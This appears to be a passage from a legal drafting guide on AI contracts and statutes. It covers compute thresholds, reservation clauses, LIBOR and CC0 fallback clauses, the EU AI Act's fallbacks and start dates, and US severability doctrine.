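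On 30 July 2026, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 as the threshold for general-purpose models. The law firm dates the Commission's guidelines to 2026, but the text itself is dated 18 July 2025. A contract that uses these figures should therefore identify the version of the guidelines by date or copy out the figures.

### Measures that go out of date

A numerical threshold relies on a measure that is only indirectly related to the drafter's concern. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and it can become less accurate over time. Better training methods produce the same capabilities with fewer operations, so dangerous models may fall below the threshold. As hardware gets cheaper, more models exceed it, including some far less capable than the most advanced.

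Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU's 10^25 threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold "when necessary" but lets the Commission decide when that is, so a duty to update with no date or test is weak protection against an outdated number.

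California's arrangement is slower still, because the Department of Technology can only recommend a change and the legislature has to enact it. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the RAISE Act copies SB 53's main definitions but lets regulators make rules. A regulator can usually act faster than a legislature, but relying on one carries the same risk as a moving reference to other law.

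Changing one threshold can also change another that depends on it. Suppose the Commission raised the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations to relieve developers of less advanced models. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would normally leave the systemic-risk class. If a company modifying that model did not know its training compute and could not estimate it, the substitute threshold would then fall from about 3.3 × 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^22. A company that used 10^24 operations for the modification would become a provider because of a change intended to reduce regulation. Before adopting linked thresholds, a drafter should test each one with a few plausible future values.

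Any measure of computing will miss some changes to a model. A short round of fine-tuning, for example, can remove much of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests while using a tiny fraction of the original computing. Drafters can address this by combining a computing threshold with a judgement about what the model can do, as the Commission's guidelines do for general-purpose models. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the definition even if its training used 10^24 operations, while an unusually capable model trained with fewer than 10^23 is inside it. This makes the definition more accurate, but developers can no longer tell from the number alone whether it covers their model.

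### Vague terms and local meanings

Neutral terms are often broad, which can make them vague. SB 53 defines neither "cyberattack" nor "meaningful human oversight", and two engineers could easily disagree about whether a person who approves a thousand actions an hour provides meaningful oversight. A vague term in a contract mainly causes disputes about what the parties meant, but US courts may refuse to enforce a statute if people cannot tell what it forbids. Vagueness challenges have succeeded against parts of California's children's design law.

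Examples reduce the problem without narrowing the definition. GPLv3 lists copying, distribution and making available to the public as kinds of propagation, so most readers don't have to apply the general test. The Commission's guidelines likewise describe models that meet the definition and models that don't.

A court may also give a neutral term its local meaning. The Free Software Foundation expected "derivative work", a term from US copyright law, to cause little trouble in GPLv3, because every copyright system recognises something similar. The complaints came mainly from American licensing lawyers, who argued that the licence misstated what a derivative work was under their own statute and applied its conditions to too much software. The Foundation disagreed, but replaced the term with a reference to a modified version that needs permission under the applicable copyright law.

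A court is less likely to read an existing meaning into an unfamiliar word such as "propagate". The words inside the definition need the same care. The definition of "convey" depends on "copies", and the parties in London and Munich disagreed about whether weights are a copy. The Foundation also left the boundaries of an organisation to local law, so sending a program to a sister company may count as conveying it in one country but not in another.

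For a contract about weights, a drafter could avoid both problems like this:

> To "release" the Weights means to let anyone other than the Developer's own employees download or receive the file that contains them. A company in the same group as the Developer is a separate person for this purpose. This meaning applies in every country, even if local law uses the word differently.

A court could still disagree about who is an employee, for instance if the developer uses contractors. The drafter could avoid that question too by listing in a schedule the people who may receive the file.

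### Reservation clauses and the Antarctic Treaty

When the parties disagree about the question and no definition will satisfy both, a reservation clause lets them cooperate without settling it. The best-known example is Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959.

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlap. Most other countries recognise none of the claims. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but said they had grounds to. All nine were among the twelve original signatories of the Antarctic Treaty, which agreed to use the continent only for peaceful purposes and to cooperate in research there. Without a clause reserving its legal position, each would have taken a risk by joining, because admitting foreign inspectors might have seemed to give up a claim and cooperating with a claimant might have seemed to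 accept one.

Article IV removes that risk in two steps. Its first paragraph provides that nothing in the treaty renounces a claim, weakens the grounds for one or affects a country's position on other countries' claims. Its second paragraph provides that nothing that happens while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim, and that no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. The status term in the logo contract lacked this second step. Years of conduct can be stronger evidence than a signature, but the term covered only what the parties admitted by signing, not what they did later.

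The treaty also contains rules that do not depend on who owns the land. Inspectors may enter any station. Jurisdiction over inspectors and exchanged scientists belongs to their own country, so it depends on nationality rather than territory.

Where the treaty has no such rule, the reservation leaves a gap. In 2008 the Federal Court of Australia ordered a Japanese company to stop killing whales in a sanctuary off the part of Antarctica that Australia claims. Japan does not recognise the claim, and the company kept whaling. Article IV protected both countries' positions, but it could not determine whose law applied to the ships.

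The picture library and the AI developer could adapt both steps of Article IV:

> *Reservation.* Nothing in this licence, and nothing either party does under it, is an admission that model weights are or are not a copy of any Picture. Neither party may use this licence, or anything done under it, as evidence on that question.

The library still needs its separate duty to delete the weights, because a reservation creates no duties about them. The clause also binds only those two parties. Another photographer who sues the developer could show the licence to a court, but the first sentence would make it weak evidence.

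A drafter may want to prepare for one answer to a question while leaving the question open. Lawyers disagree about whether a public licence is a contract, and US and English courts generally enforce a contractual promise only if each side gives something in return. The Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence has a sentence that begins "To the extent this Public License may be interpreted as a contract" and then states what each side gives. The exchange is therefore already in place if a court decides that the licence is a contract. Otherwise the sentence has no effect, and the licensor has conceded nothing by including it.

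Under its reservation about liability, SB 53 adds to the duties in other laws and does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so someone injured by a model can still sue the developer for negligence. The California Legislature did not specify how the Act should affect such a case. The developer could present its compliance as proof of reasonable care, and the injured person could present a violation as proof of carelessness. A legislature that wants to keep its safety rules out of liability cases has to include a term on evidence, like the second sentence of the library's clause.

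## Writing a fallback clause: trigger, substitute and end date

Neutral definitions and reservation clauses keep a text from depending on a disputed answer. Some terms have to depend on something outside the text. A floating-rate loan needs a published interest rate, and a duty to meet a technical standard means little until someone writes the standard. If that outside element may fail or disappear, the drafter needs a fallback clause. The one in the logo contract could be short because the assignment and the licence cost the client nothing extra and took effect at once. A clause that may have to replace a price, a test or a deadline years later should answer six questions, in this order:

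1. What counts as failure?
2. Who declares that it has happened?
3. What replaces the failed provision?
4. What adjustment keeps the bargain roughly the same?
5. From what date does the replacement apply?
6. Can the original provision come back?

The answers to the first two questions make up the trigger. Lawyers had to work through all six when LIBOR, then the world's dominant benchmark interest rate, ended.

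### LIBOR and its old fallbacks

LIBOR, formerly the London Interbank Offered Rate, was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow without collateral. An administrator calculated it each working day from figures that a panel of banks submitted. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Regulations Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2023), more than $200 trillion of contracts used it. Most were derivatives, contracts whose payments depend on something else, such as a rate or a price.

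After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, most banks turned to other kinds of borrowing, so the panel had few real transactions to base its figures on. Investigators also found that some banks had manipulated LIBOR. In 2017 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulated the administrator, announced that the remaining banks would support LIBOR only until the end of 2021. The main dollar rates later got an extension to 30 June 2023.

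Many contracts already had a fallback, but it suited a brief interruption in LIBOR better than a permanent end. Under one common version, someone had to ask several banks what they would charge each other for a loan. This method had the same weakness as LIBOR, because banks that no longer made such loans had no real rate to quote. Under another version, the parties kept using the last published LIBOR rate, which turned a floating-rate loan into a fixed-rate one for the rest of its term.

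### Defining the failure and naming who declares it

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which publishes standard terms for derivatives, finished new LIBOR fallbacks in October 2020, and they took effect in January 2021. ISDA (2021) treats a temporary interruption in LIBOR differently from its permanent end. If sterling LIBOR is missing from the screen at 11:55 a.m. on a given day, the parties first look for it elsewhere. If they have not found it by 4 p.m., they use a rate recommended by the administrator or, failing that, by its supervisor. If neither has recommended one, the person who calculates the payments chooses a commercially reasonable alternative. LIBOR applies again once it reappears.

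Permanent replacement requires one of three public statements:

- The administrator announces that it has stopped or will stop providing the rate permanently or indefinitely, and no successor will continue it.
- The administrator's supervisor, the currency's central bank, or a court or insolvency official with authority over the administrator announces the same thing.
- For LIBOR only, the supervisor announces that the rate no longer represents the market it is meant to measure, or will stop doing so on a stated date, and that this will not change.

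The second trigger covers an administrator that is bankrupt or refuses to make an announcement. The third covers a rate that is still published but no longer represents the market it was meant to measure. ISDA (2020) asked market participants whether to include this third trigger. The FCA later proposed to have the administrator publish a "synthetic" version of three dollar LIBOR rates until the end of September 2024, while stating that these figures did not represent the original market. A fallback that applied only "if LIBOR is no longer published" would not have taken effect during that period.

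The third trigger also requires the supervisor to make its statement knowing that it will activate fallbacks in contracts, so an official who criticises LIBOR in a speech can't accidentally change the rate on trillions of dollars of contracts. According to the law firm Ashurst, the FCA's announcement of 5 March 2021 included wording to satisfy this requirement. Before ISDA settled the trigger, the administrator wrote to explain how it would respond if the FCA found LIBOR unrepresentative. A drafter who plans to rely on another body's statement should likewise find out beforehand whether that body is willing to make it, and in what words.

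### Choosing a substitute and adjusting it

The substitute for dollar contracts was based on the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight with US Treasury securities as collateral. Sterling contracts use SONIA, an overnight rate that the Bank of England administers.

ISDA also provided for the failure of the substitute. The sterling terms start with an adjusted version of SONIA that Bloomberg publishes. If Bloomberg permanently stops publishing it, the parties use SONIA itself. If SONIA also ends, they use its officially recommended successor, or the Bank of England's policy rate if there is none. Each step has its own trigger. The last step is very unlikely to fail while the UK has a central bank that sets interest rates. Any such sequence should end with a step that is similarly unlikely to fail.

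SOFR could not simply take LIBOR's place at the same number. LIBOR included a premium for the risk that a bank would not repay, and usually for lending over a longer period, while SOFR is a rate for secured overnight loans. Replacing one with the other would have moved money from lenders to borrowers. ISDA therefore added a fixed spread, which Willkie's *ISDA Publishes IBOR Fallbacks Supplement Protocol* (2020) describes as the median historical difference between the two rates over five years:

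spread = median of (LIBOR − replacement rate) over five years

A median is less sensitive than an average to a few weeks of market panic. For three-month dollar LIBOR the spread is 0.26161 percentage points, a figure that Congress also wrote into the U.S. Code. Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million, the replacement rate is 5%, and interest is due for 90 days of a 360-day year:

interest = principal × (replacement rate + spread) × days / 360

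$100,000,000 × (0.05 + 0.0026161) × 90 / 360 = $1,315,402.50

Without the spread the company would pay $1,250,000, so the lender would lose $65,402.50 in a single quarter.

The fixed spread is based on the typical past gap between LIBOR and the replacement rate, which may differ from what the gap would have been later. If LIBOR would have been only 0.10 points above the replacement rate in that quarter, the company pays $40,402.50 more than it would have under the old contract. A spread that followed the true gap would avoid this, but nobody could calculate it without LIBOR.

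Congress phased in the change for consumer loans over one year. The adjustment starts at the actual gap on the last day of LIBOR and moves in a straight line to the fixed spread. If the gap on that day was 0.10 points, a borrower would pay an adjustment of about 0.18 points six months later.

The trigger and the replacement also had different dates. ISDA (2021) confirmed on 5 March 2021 that the FCA's announcement had fixed the spreads that day, although the fallbacks for dollar contracts would apply only after 30 June 2023. Companies therefore knew the exact adjustment more than two years before it took effect.

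### Contracts without a workable fallback

New derivatives that used ISDA's definitions contained the fallbacks automatically from 25 January 2021. Both sides had to agree to change older ones, so ISDA offered a protocol, a single document that changed the existing contracts between any two firms that joined it. ISDA reported that 257 firms had joined by the time the protocol launched. The protocol did not solve the problem for contracts such as bonds, where thousands of investors may have to agree to a change.

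Some US states passed laws for the contracts that remained, and in March 2022 Congress passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act to give the whole country one set of rules. The result depends on the fallback in the old contract:

| Fallback in the old contract | Rate after 30 June 2023 |
|---|---|
| A specific rate not based on LIBOR | That rate |
| None, or only a poll of banks or a rate based on LIBOR | The SOFR-based rate selected by the Federal Reserve Board |
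| A named person chooses the rate | That person's choice, or the Board's rate if the person does not choose in time |

The Act voids any fallback that relies on polling banks or on LIBOR itself. It also gives the named person a strong reason to choose the Board's rate, because it protects them from lawsuits over that choice but not over the choice of another rate. Once they choose the Board's rate, they cannot reverse the decision. Parties could agree in writing to stay outside the Act altogether.

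Under the Act, switching to the Board's rate is not a breach and gives nobody a right to suspend or end the contract, and the new rate counts as a "commercially reasonable" replacement. A private fallback clause should include similar wording, because a party that dislikes the substitute may otherwise argue that the original deal is over.

Congress could fix these contracts because they shared a problem that one formula could solve. AI contracts vary much more, so their drafters should not expect Congress to do the same for them.

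### CC0: a waiver, a licence and a promise

CC0 is a Creative Commons text for authors who want to give up all copyright in a work. Its fallbacks have to deal with countries that do not allow authors to give up their rights. They need no price adjustment, because CC0 involves no payment.

*CC0 Development Process* records the objections to the drafts that Creative Commons published in 2008. Many concerned moral rights, which typically include an author's right to be named and to object to distortions of the work. Commenters pointed out that German authors cannot give up these rights, that Australian authors can consent to particular acts but not waive the rights, and that a waiver in the UK may need a signature.

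Creative Commons responded with three tiers. The author first waives all copyright and related rights as far as the law allows. To the extent that the waiver fails, the author grants everyone a free, irrevocable and unconditional licence. If part of the licence fails too, the author promises not to assert the remaining rights against users. Drafters can also use these tiers for model weights.

In *Validity of the Creative Commons Zero 1.0 Universal Public Domain Dedication*, the Berlin lawyer Kreutzer examined each tier under German law. The waiver fails for an author's copyright because German law treats economic and moral rights as inseparable, so the author can neither waive nor transfer the copyright. The waiver works for the database right, which protects an investment and includes no moral rights. A publisher that applies CC0 to a database may therefore waive the database right but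 need the fallback licence for copyright. CC0 can handle this because its fallback applies only "to the extent" that the waiver fails.

Kreutzer concludes that the licence is valid. German law strikes out standard terms that unreasonably disadvantage the other party, but the licence's terms only benefit the user. German law also exempts free public licences from certain rights to payment that authors otherwise cannot give up in advance. However, the licence doesn't completely remove moral rights, so an author may still be able to object to a distortion of the work.

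The third tier has to cover those remaining rights. Kreutzer considers the promise binding, so a user sued by the author could use it as a defence and claim damages for the unjustified lawsuit. John Hendrik Weitzmann, who commented on the drafts, thought such a promise was probably the only solution in countries like Germany, but doubted that courts would readily uphold a way around mandatory law. That doubt is serious in cases of gross distortion, because the promise would have almost the same effect as a waiver that the law forbids.

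Kreutzer notes that most German legal scholars would treat an invalid dedication to the public as an unlimited licence even if CC0 had no fallback. The fallback is still useful because courts elsewhere may be less accommodating. Kreutzer advised Europeana, which collects catalogue data from European libraries and museums, to name both the waiver and the fallback licence in its contracts with those institutions so that they would understand what they were agreeing to.

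CC0's licence applies if the waiver is "judged legally invalid or ineffective", a trigger that could leave everyone without a licence until a court rules. CC0 solves this by backdating the licence to the day the author applied CC0 to the work. Suppose a photographer applies CC0 to a picture in 2020, a Munich publisher prints it in 2022 and a court rejects the waiver in 2026. The backdated licence covers the 2022 printing. Without backdating, the publisher might have infringed copyright for four years while relying on a text meant to permit the use.

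A fallback also covers only what its drafter included. Creative Commons' *CC0 FAQ* explains that CC0 leaves out patents to keep the text simple. In *I edited the CC0 license to solve patent issue, need some advice*, a programmer posting as public final Stvk (2024) wanted protection against patent claims, so they added patents to the list of rights at the start of a renamed copy. Because all three tiers refer to that list, this one addition extended them all to patents.

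### Missing standards and codes in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. It depends on European standards organisations to turn these requirements into detailed technical standards. If a provider follows an officially published standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

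Article 41 is the fallback for missing standards. It allows the European Commission to issue its own "common specifications" if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline or produce something unsuitable. The Commission can do this only if the EU's Official Journal lists no suitable standard and is unlikely to list one within a reasonable time. Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as a standard. If the Journal later lists a standard on the same requirements, the Commission must repeal the specifications. LIBOR's permanent fallbacks have no equivalent way to return to the first choice.

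Article 56(9) is a fallback for the code of practice on general-purpose AI models, which developers can follow to show that they meet their duties. The Commission may issue common rules if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025, or if its AI Office finds the code inadequate. The code appeared in July 2025, so the first trigger did not occur.

Under both articles the Commission "may" act, so a failure allows it to provide a substitute but does not require it to. This turned out to be a weakness for high-risk systems. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, describes standards, common specifications and other guidance as all delayed, so the common specifications were late along with the standards they were supposed to replace.

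The delay matters most to manufacturers that build AI into regulated products. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies the relevant standards. For a product that is also a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can do this only if it has applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. If neither exists, the manufacturer needs an outside assessment.

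Under a similar fallback in the AI Act, the Commission may issue common rules if it considers a code on labelling AI-generated content inadequate. Legislators kept this fallback when they reworded the provision in 2026. Unlike Article 56(9), the provision does not mention a code that is never finished. The Commission could argue that a missing code is inadequate, but Article 56(9) lists the two cases separately, which suggests that legislators treat them as different.

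One of the 2026 amendments to the AI Act shows how changing one provision can undermine a trigger in another. Article 56(9) still refers to an assessment by the AI Office, but legislators rewrote the provision on that assessment and gave the task to the Commission. This probably causes no trouble, because the Act treats references to the AI Office as references to the Commission. Without such a rule, the fallback could have depended on an assessment that nobody was required to make.

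### From a conditional start to fixed dates

Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, with the standards still unfinished, the Commission proposed to make the start conditional. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the duties would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission decided that the standards and other compliance tools were available, and to AI built into regulated products twelve months after that decision.

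The proposal also had long-stop dates, fixed dates when a rule takes effect even if its trigger has not occurred. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives these as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the conditional start but kept both long-stop dates as fixed starting dates. Removing the condition had a limited effect, because it could have brought the duties forward only if the Commission had made its decision before 2 June 2027 for stand-alone systems, or before 2 August 2027 for products. With a later decision, the long-stop date would have come first.

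Legislators explained in the preamble why the start had to move, and the law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), also points to the late standards. The preamble refers to legal certainty and a wish to avoid further delays, but gives no express reason for removing the condition. Certainty is the most likely reason, because under the Commission's plan a provider of stand-alone systems could have had as little as six months' notice of a start date that could fall anywhere in a long period.

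A moving date would also have made it harder to tell which systems the duties cover. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If the Commission could choose the starting date, it would also choose the cut-off for this exemption. A provider planning a launch for autumn 2027 would not know whether its product would be exempt, and once the Commission set the date, the provider would have a reason to launch before it.

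A fixed date can arrive before the standards are ready, as the original one nearly did. The amending Regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have started. The long-stop dates carried the same risk. Legislators gave up a possible earlier start to give companies fixed dates they could plan around. A later legislature could still postpone those dates again.

### Automatic and declared triggers

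An automatic trigger depends on a fact that people can check for themselves, such as a date or the absence of a publication, while a declared trigger depends on a statement by a named person or body.

Nobody can block an automatic trigger by staying silent, but a simple one can miss the real problem, as "no longer published" would have missed synthetic LIBOR. If the trigger is subtler, such as "no longer reliable", the parties may disagree about whether it has occurred. A declaration settles that question at a known moment and can take quality into account. But the declaring body may delay, cease to exist or have an interest in the outcome. The Commission, for instance, has to judge the adequacy of a code that its own AI Office helped to organise. A court ruling, the usual trigger when a fallback replaces an invalid statute, is also a declaration, and a higher court can reverse it.

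The choice of trigger should depend on how much harm a mistaken switch would do. If CC0's fallback licence applies where the waiver was valid, nobody loses anything, so a broad automatic trigger is suitable. A premature switch away from LIBOR would have moved large sums between the parties, which justified waiting for a formal statement.

For most AI contracts with money or safety at stake, the best choice is a declaration by a body with no interest in the result, backed up by an automatic trigger in case that body does nothing. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that must pass a safety test maintained by an independent institute:

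> *Test.* The Supplier must test each new version of the System with the Institute's Test. The pass mark is 90 points.
>
> *Trigger.* The Substitute applies if the Institute or the national standards body announces that the Institute has permanently stopped maintaining the Test. It also applies if the Institute publishes no update for 18 months, whatever the reason.
>
> *Substitute.* The Supplier must use the test that the national standards body recommends for such systems. If that body recommends none within 60 days of the trigger, the Supplier must keep using the last version of the Institute's Test, with the same pass mark.
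>
> *Adjustment.* An independent tester must run the old and new tests on the last five versions of the System. The new pass mark is the highest mark at which every version that passed the old test also passes the new test.
>
> *Date.* The new test applies to versions released more than 120 days after the trigger. Until then, the last version of the Institute's Test applies.
>
> *Return.* If the Institute resumes work on the Test, the new test stays in place unless both parties agree otherwise in writing.
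>
> *Continuity.* A change of test under this clause is not a breach and gives neither party a right to end this contract.

The adjustment is the weakest part because the tester has only five versions of one system to work from, whereas ISDA calculated its spread from five years of daily figures. If one version passed the old test comfortably but does badly on the new one, the new pass mark will be very low. The hospital could ask for a minimum pass mark or let the tester exclude an unusual result. Letting the tester exclude results gives it some discretion, so the contract should also settle who appoints the tester and what happens if the parties cannot agree on one.

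## Severability and backup provisions in statutes

Few legislatures plan in detail for courts striking down part of a statute, so when this happens in the US, judges usually have to work out how much of the rest survives.

### The federal test and California's three questions

The usual federal test comes from the Supreme Court case *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987). When Congress deregulated the airlines, it gave workers who lost their jobs priority for vacancies at other airlines. It also let either house of Congress veto the regulations implementing this priority. The veto was invalid because the Court had already ruled that one house cannot make law alone. The airlines argued that the duty to hire these workers was therefore invalid too.

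The Court disagreed. Under its test, a court drops the invalid part if the rest is "fully operative as a law", unless it is evident that the legislature would not have enacted the rest on its own. A severability clause creates a presumption that Congress did not want the rest to depend on the invalid part.

The opinion also included a different test, whether the remaining statute would work as Congress had intended. Fish (2015), in *Severability as Conditionality*, complains that the Supreme Court moves between several such tests without explaining why. The choice of test can affect how much of a statute survives. In 2012 four dissenting justices considered two central provisions of the Affordable Care Act unconstitutional and would therefore have struck down the whole act, including benefits for people with black lung disease that could have operated without either provision.

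State law decides whether a state statute is severable, even in a federal court. California asks three questions:

1. Can a court remove the invalid part grammatically, as a distinct piece of text?
2. Does the rest function without it?
3. Would the legislature have passed the rest if it had foreseen the ruling?

The third question is whether the legislature would have preferred the remaining part of the statute to no law at all. The comparison is with no law because a legislature would nearly always have preferred its whole statute to the remaining part. A severability clause counts in favour of keeping the rest, but neither its presence nor its absence is conclusive.

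### NetChoice v. Bonta

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act shows how long the third question can go unresolved. The legislature passed the Act unanimously in 2022 to protect children who use online services. The Act required businesses to write reports assessing the risks their services pose to children, and to estimate users' ages. It also restricted the use of children's data and of "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices.

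The state's Attorney General could seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. A service with a million child users could face a penalty of $2.5 billion for one negligent violation. Under a notice-and-cure provision, a business could avoid the penalty by fixing the problem within 90 days of a written notice.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before the Act took effect. In 2023 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked enforcement of the whole Act while the case continued.

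In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the injunction against the reports because the duty to write them probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It also left the notice-and-cure provision blocked, because a court could not separate that provision grammatically from the reports. The Act offered the cure period to businesses in substantial compliance with a group of paragraphs that included the duty to write reports. Because of that cross-reference, businesses lost a protection that nobody considered unconstitutional in itself. The judges lifted the rest of the injunction and told the district court to reconsider NetChoice's other claims and severability.

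The district court then blocked the whole Act a second time. It held that the definition of a covered business regulated speech by its content. It also held, based on the bill's history, that the legislature would not have passed the rest of the Act without the cure period. On 1 August 2022 legislators had sent a version without a cure period to the "suspense file", where bills wait for a decision on their cost. They added a 45-day period on 11 August and extended it to 90 days on 22 August, and the bill then passed.

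The state appealed again, and on 12 March 2026 the same three Ninth Circuit judges reversed most of this decision in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). NetChoice was challenging the definition on its face, meaning in general rather than as applied to one business, so it had to show how the definition worked across its full range. The court found that it had not. Some parts of the definition depend on audience data that businesses often already hold, and that data has little to do with what they publish.

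The judges kept the injunction against the limits on data use and dark patterns because key phrases were too vague. "Materially detrimental" to a child's well-being could cover anything from financial exploitation to hurt feelings. "Best interests of children" has a settled meaning in family law, where a court studies one child's circumstances, but an online business would have to apply the phrase to every child who might use its service.

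The judges could not decide the severability question. Legislators had made many other changes in August 2022, including exemptions for broadband and telecommunications services, so the dates did not show that the cure period had secured the bill's passage. NetChoice argued that removing the cure period would turn a law meant to encourage compliance into a punitive one that imposed liability without fault. The judges doubted this, since the state would apparently still have to prove negligence or intent. They also thought the district court might have given too little weight to the Act's stated purpose of protecting children. But they could not tell from the record whether legislators had considered the cure period necessary to that purpose.

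| Provision | Position after the March 2026 ruling |
|---|---|
| Reports on risks to children | Still blocked, on free speech grounds |
| Notice and cure | Still blocked, because it is tied to the reports |
| Limits on data use and dark patterns | Still blocked, as too vague |
| Age estimation | Injunction lifted |
| Whether the valid provisions can stand without the cure period | Sent back to the district court |

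By then the litigation had lasted more than three years, partly over a question that the legislature could have answered in one sentence. The Design Code has no severability clause, although the same legislature later put one in SB 53. A standard clause would have helped the state by creating a presumption of severability, but NetChoice could still have argued that the cure period was an exception. A provision stating whether the cure period was severable would have been much harder to dispute.

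### How much a detailed clause can do

A 2013 Texas abortion law required doctors who performed abortions to have admitting privileges at a nearby hospital, and clinics to meet the standards for surgical centres. Its extremely broad severability clause covered every provision, down to individual words. It also covered every application, so a requirement that was invalid for one group of people would still bind everyone else.

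In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), five Supreme Court justices struck down both requirements throughout the state anyway. They declined to review the possible applications one by one because they thought doing so would place an enormous burden on courts and litigants. Justice Alito, dissenting, replied that courts have no authority to discard valid rules just because separating them from invalid ones is too much work.

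The majority drew on *United States v. Reese*, an 1870s case. Prosecutors had charged two Kentucky election inspectors under a federal statute after they refused to count the vote of William Garner, an African American. The Court read the statute as punishing all interference with voting, whether or not race was the reason, and the Fifteenth Amendment did not allow a statute that broad. It refused to limit the statute to racial cases because that would be "to make a new law, not to enforce an old one". Walsh, in *Partial Unconstitutionality*, points out that the Court rejected this approach in 1960 but has continued to quote *Reese* as a warning to legislatures that pass overbroad laws and leave judges to narrow them.

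*Whole Woman's Health* has been a weaker precedent since 2022, when the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion and criticised its earlier abortion cases for ignoring the ordinary rules on severability. But the earlier majority's practical complaint still has some force, because a clause requiring judges to keep every valid application does not specify which applications are valid. If a legislature can foresee a narrower rule that would be valid, it should write that rule down.

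Outside abortion cases, the Court has recently followed severability clauses closely. Congress banned automated calls to mobile phones in 1991, and in 2015 it exempted calls to collect government-backed debts. Political consultants who wanted to make automated calls argued that the exemption made the ban discriminate by content. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Court agreed but removed the exemption and kept the ban, so the consultants still could not make their calls.

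The lead opinion relied on a 1934 severability clause, which covered the later provisions because Congress had added them to the same Act. Severing an exemption this way extends the duty to people the legislature meant to spare. If a legislature would rather have the duty struck down than lose the exemption, it has to say so.

### Baude and Walsh on what severability is

Much of the uncertainty comes from asking what a legislature would have done about a ruling it did not foresee. Walsh thinks courts ask this because they see judicial review as cutting invalid words out of a statute. On that view, the cut leaves a statute that nobody passed, so the judge has to ask whether the legislature would have wanted it.

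Walsh proposes to return to an older view, which he calls displacement. Judges apply the Constitution instead of the statute where the two conflict, and apply the statute everywhere else, without cutting anything out of it. According to Walsh, American courts worked this way for decades before the hypothetical question of what the legislature would have wanted appeared in the 1850s. He concludes that modern severability doctrine destroys law more than it saves it, because its distinctive effect is to strike down valid provisions. For example, the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that binding sentencing guidelines were unconstitutional in some cases, and then made them non-binding in all cases because it thought Congress would have preferred that.

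Baude (2023) similarly argues in *Severability First Principles* that severability is the question of what the law is once the Constitution has displaced part of a statute. Everything valid still applies unless something with the force of law provides otherwise. Under an inseverability clause, if one part of a statute fails, other named parts or the whole statute fail with it. Such a clause has the force of law because the legislature enacted it, unlike legislators' unwritten hopes.

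Fish would go slightly further and let judges infer from the text that one provision depends on another. If a statute fixes petrol prices and orders data collection solely to help fix them, the duty to collect data serves no purpose without the price rule.

All three accounts would probably save the rest of the Design Code. No clause makes the Code's other provisions depend on the cure period, and they still make sense and serve a purpose without it. The August 2022 amendments would not matter.

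The drawback is that a statute may survive in a form that no majority would have voted for. In *Conditionality as Opposed to Inseverability*, Campbell (2015) argues that courts should avoid this by always striking down the whole statute, so that Congress can legislate afresh. Fish replies that Congress often cannot do so. By 2012, for instance, the majority that had passed the Affordable Care Act no longer existed. This is a good objection to Campbell's rule, but a statute distorted by severance can be equally hard to repeal. Fish himself quotes Justice Scalia's remark, during oral argument over the Act, that repeal would need 60 votes in the Senate.

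It is safer for the legislature to choose in advance. Walsh notes that severability clauses would be unnecessary under his approach but remain useful as long as judges ask the hypothetical question, which California courts still do.

### Backups that supply a substitute

A severability clause only keeps the rest of a statute in force when part of it fails. A legislature can also write a substitutive fallback, Dorf's term for a provision that replaces the failed part. The fallback is meant to preserve as much of the legislature's work as possible.

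The best-known example comes from the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings. The Act set a lower ceiling for the federal deficit each year. If the forecast deficit was too high, budget officials from the White House and Congress calculated spending cuts and sent them to the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office. The Comptroller General reported the final figures to the President, who had to order the cuts.

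In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985 unconstitutionally gave executive power to the Comptroller General, an official whom Congress could remove. The problem arose from two provisions together, so the Court could have solved it by striking down either the Comptroller General's role in the budget cuts or Congress's removal power, which dated from 1921. Defenders of the Act asked the Court to strike down the removal power.

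The 1985 Act contained a backup in case the Comptroller General's role was invalid, so the Court did not have to guess what Congress would have preferred. Under the backup, the budget officials' figures went to a joint committee of Congress, which had five days to put them forward as a joint resolution. The cuts took effect if both houses passed the resolution and the President signed it. Later that month Congress used this procedure to reaffirm $11.7 billion of cuts that the President had already ordered.

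The backup kept the Act working and was legally sound because it used the ordinary way of making law. But it required members of Congress to vote for the cuts, which made it politically weak. The Act's main attraction had been that the cuts would happen automatically, without such a vote. In 1987 Congress rewrote the Act and gave the Comptroller General's task to the White House budget office.

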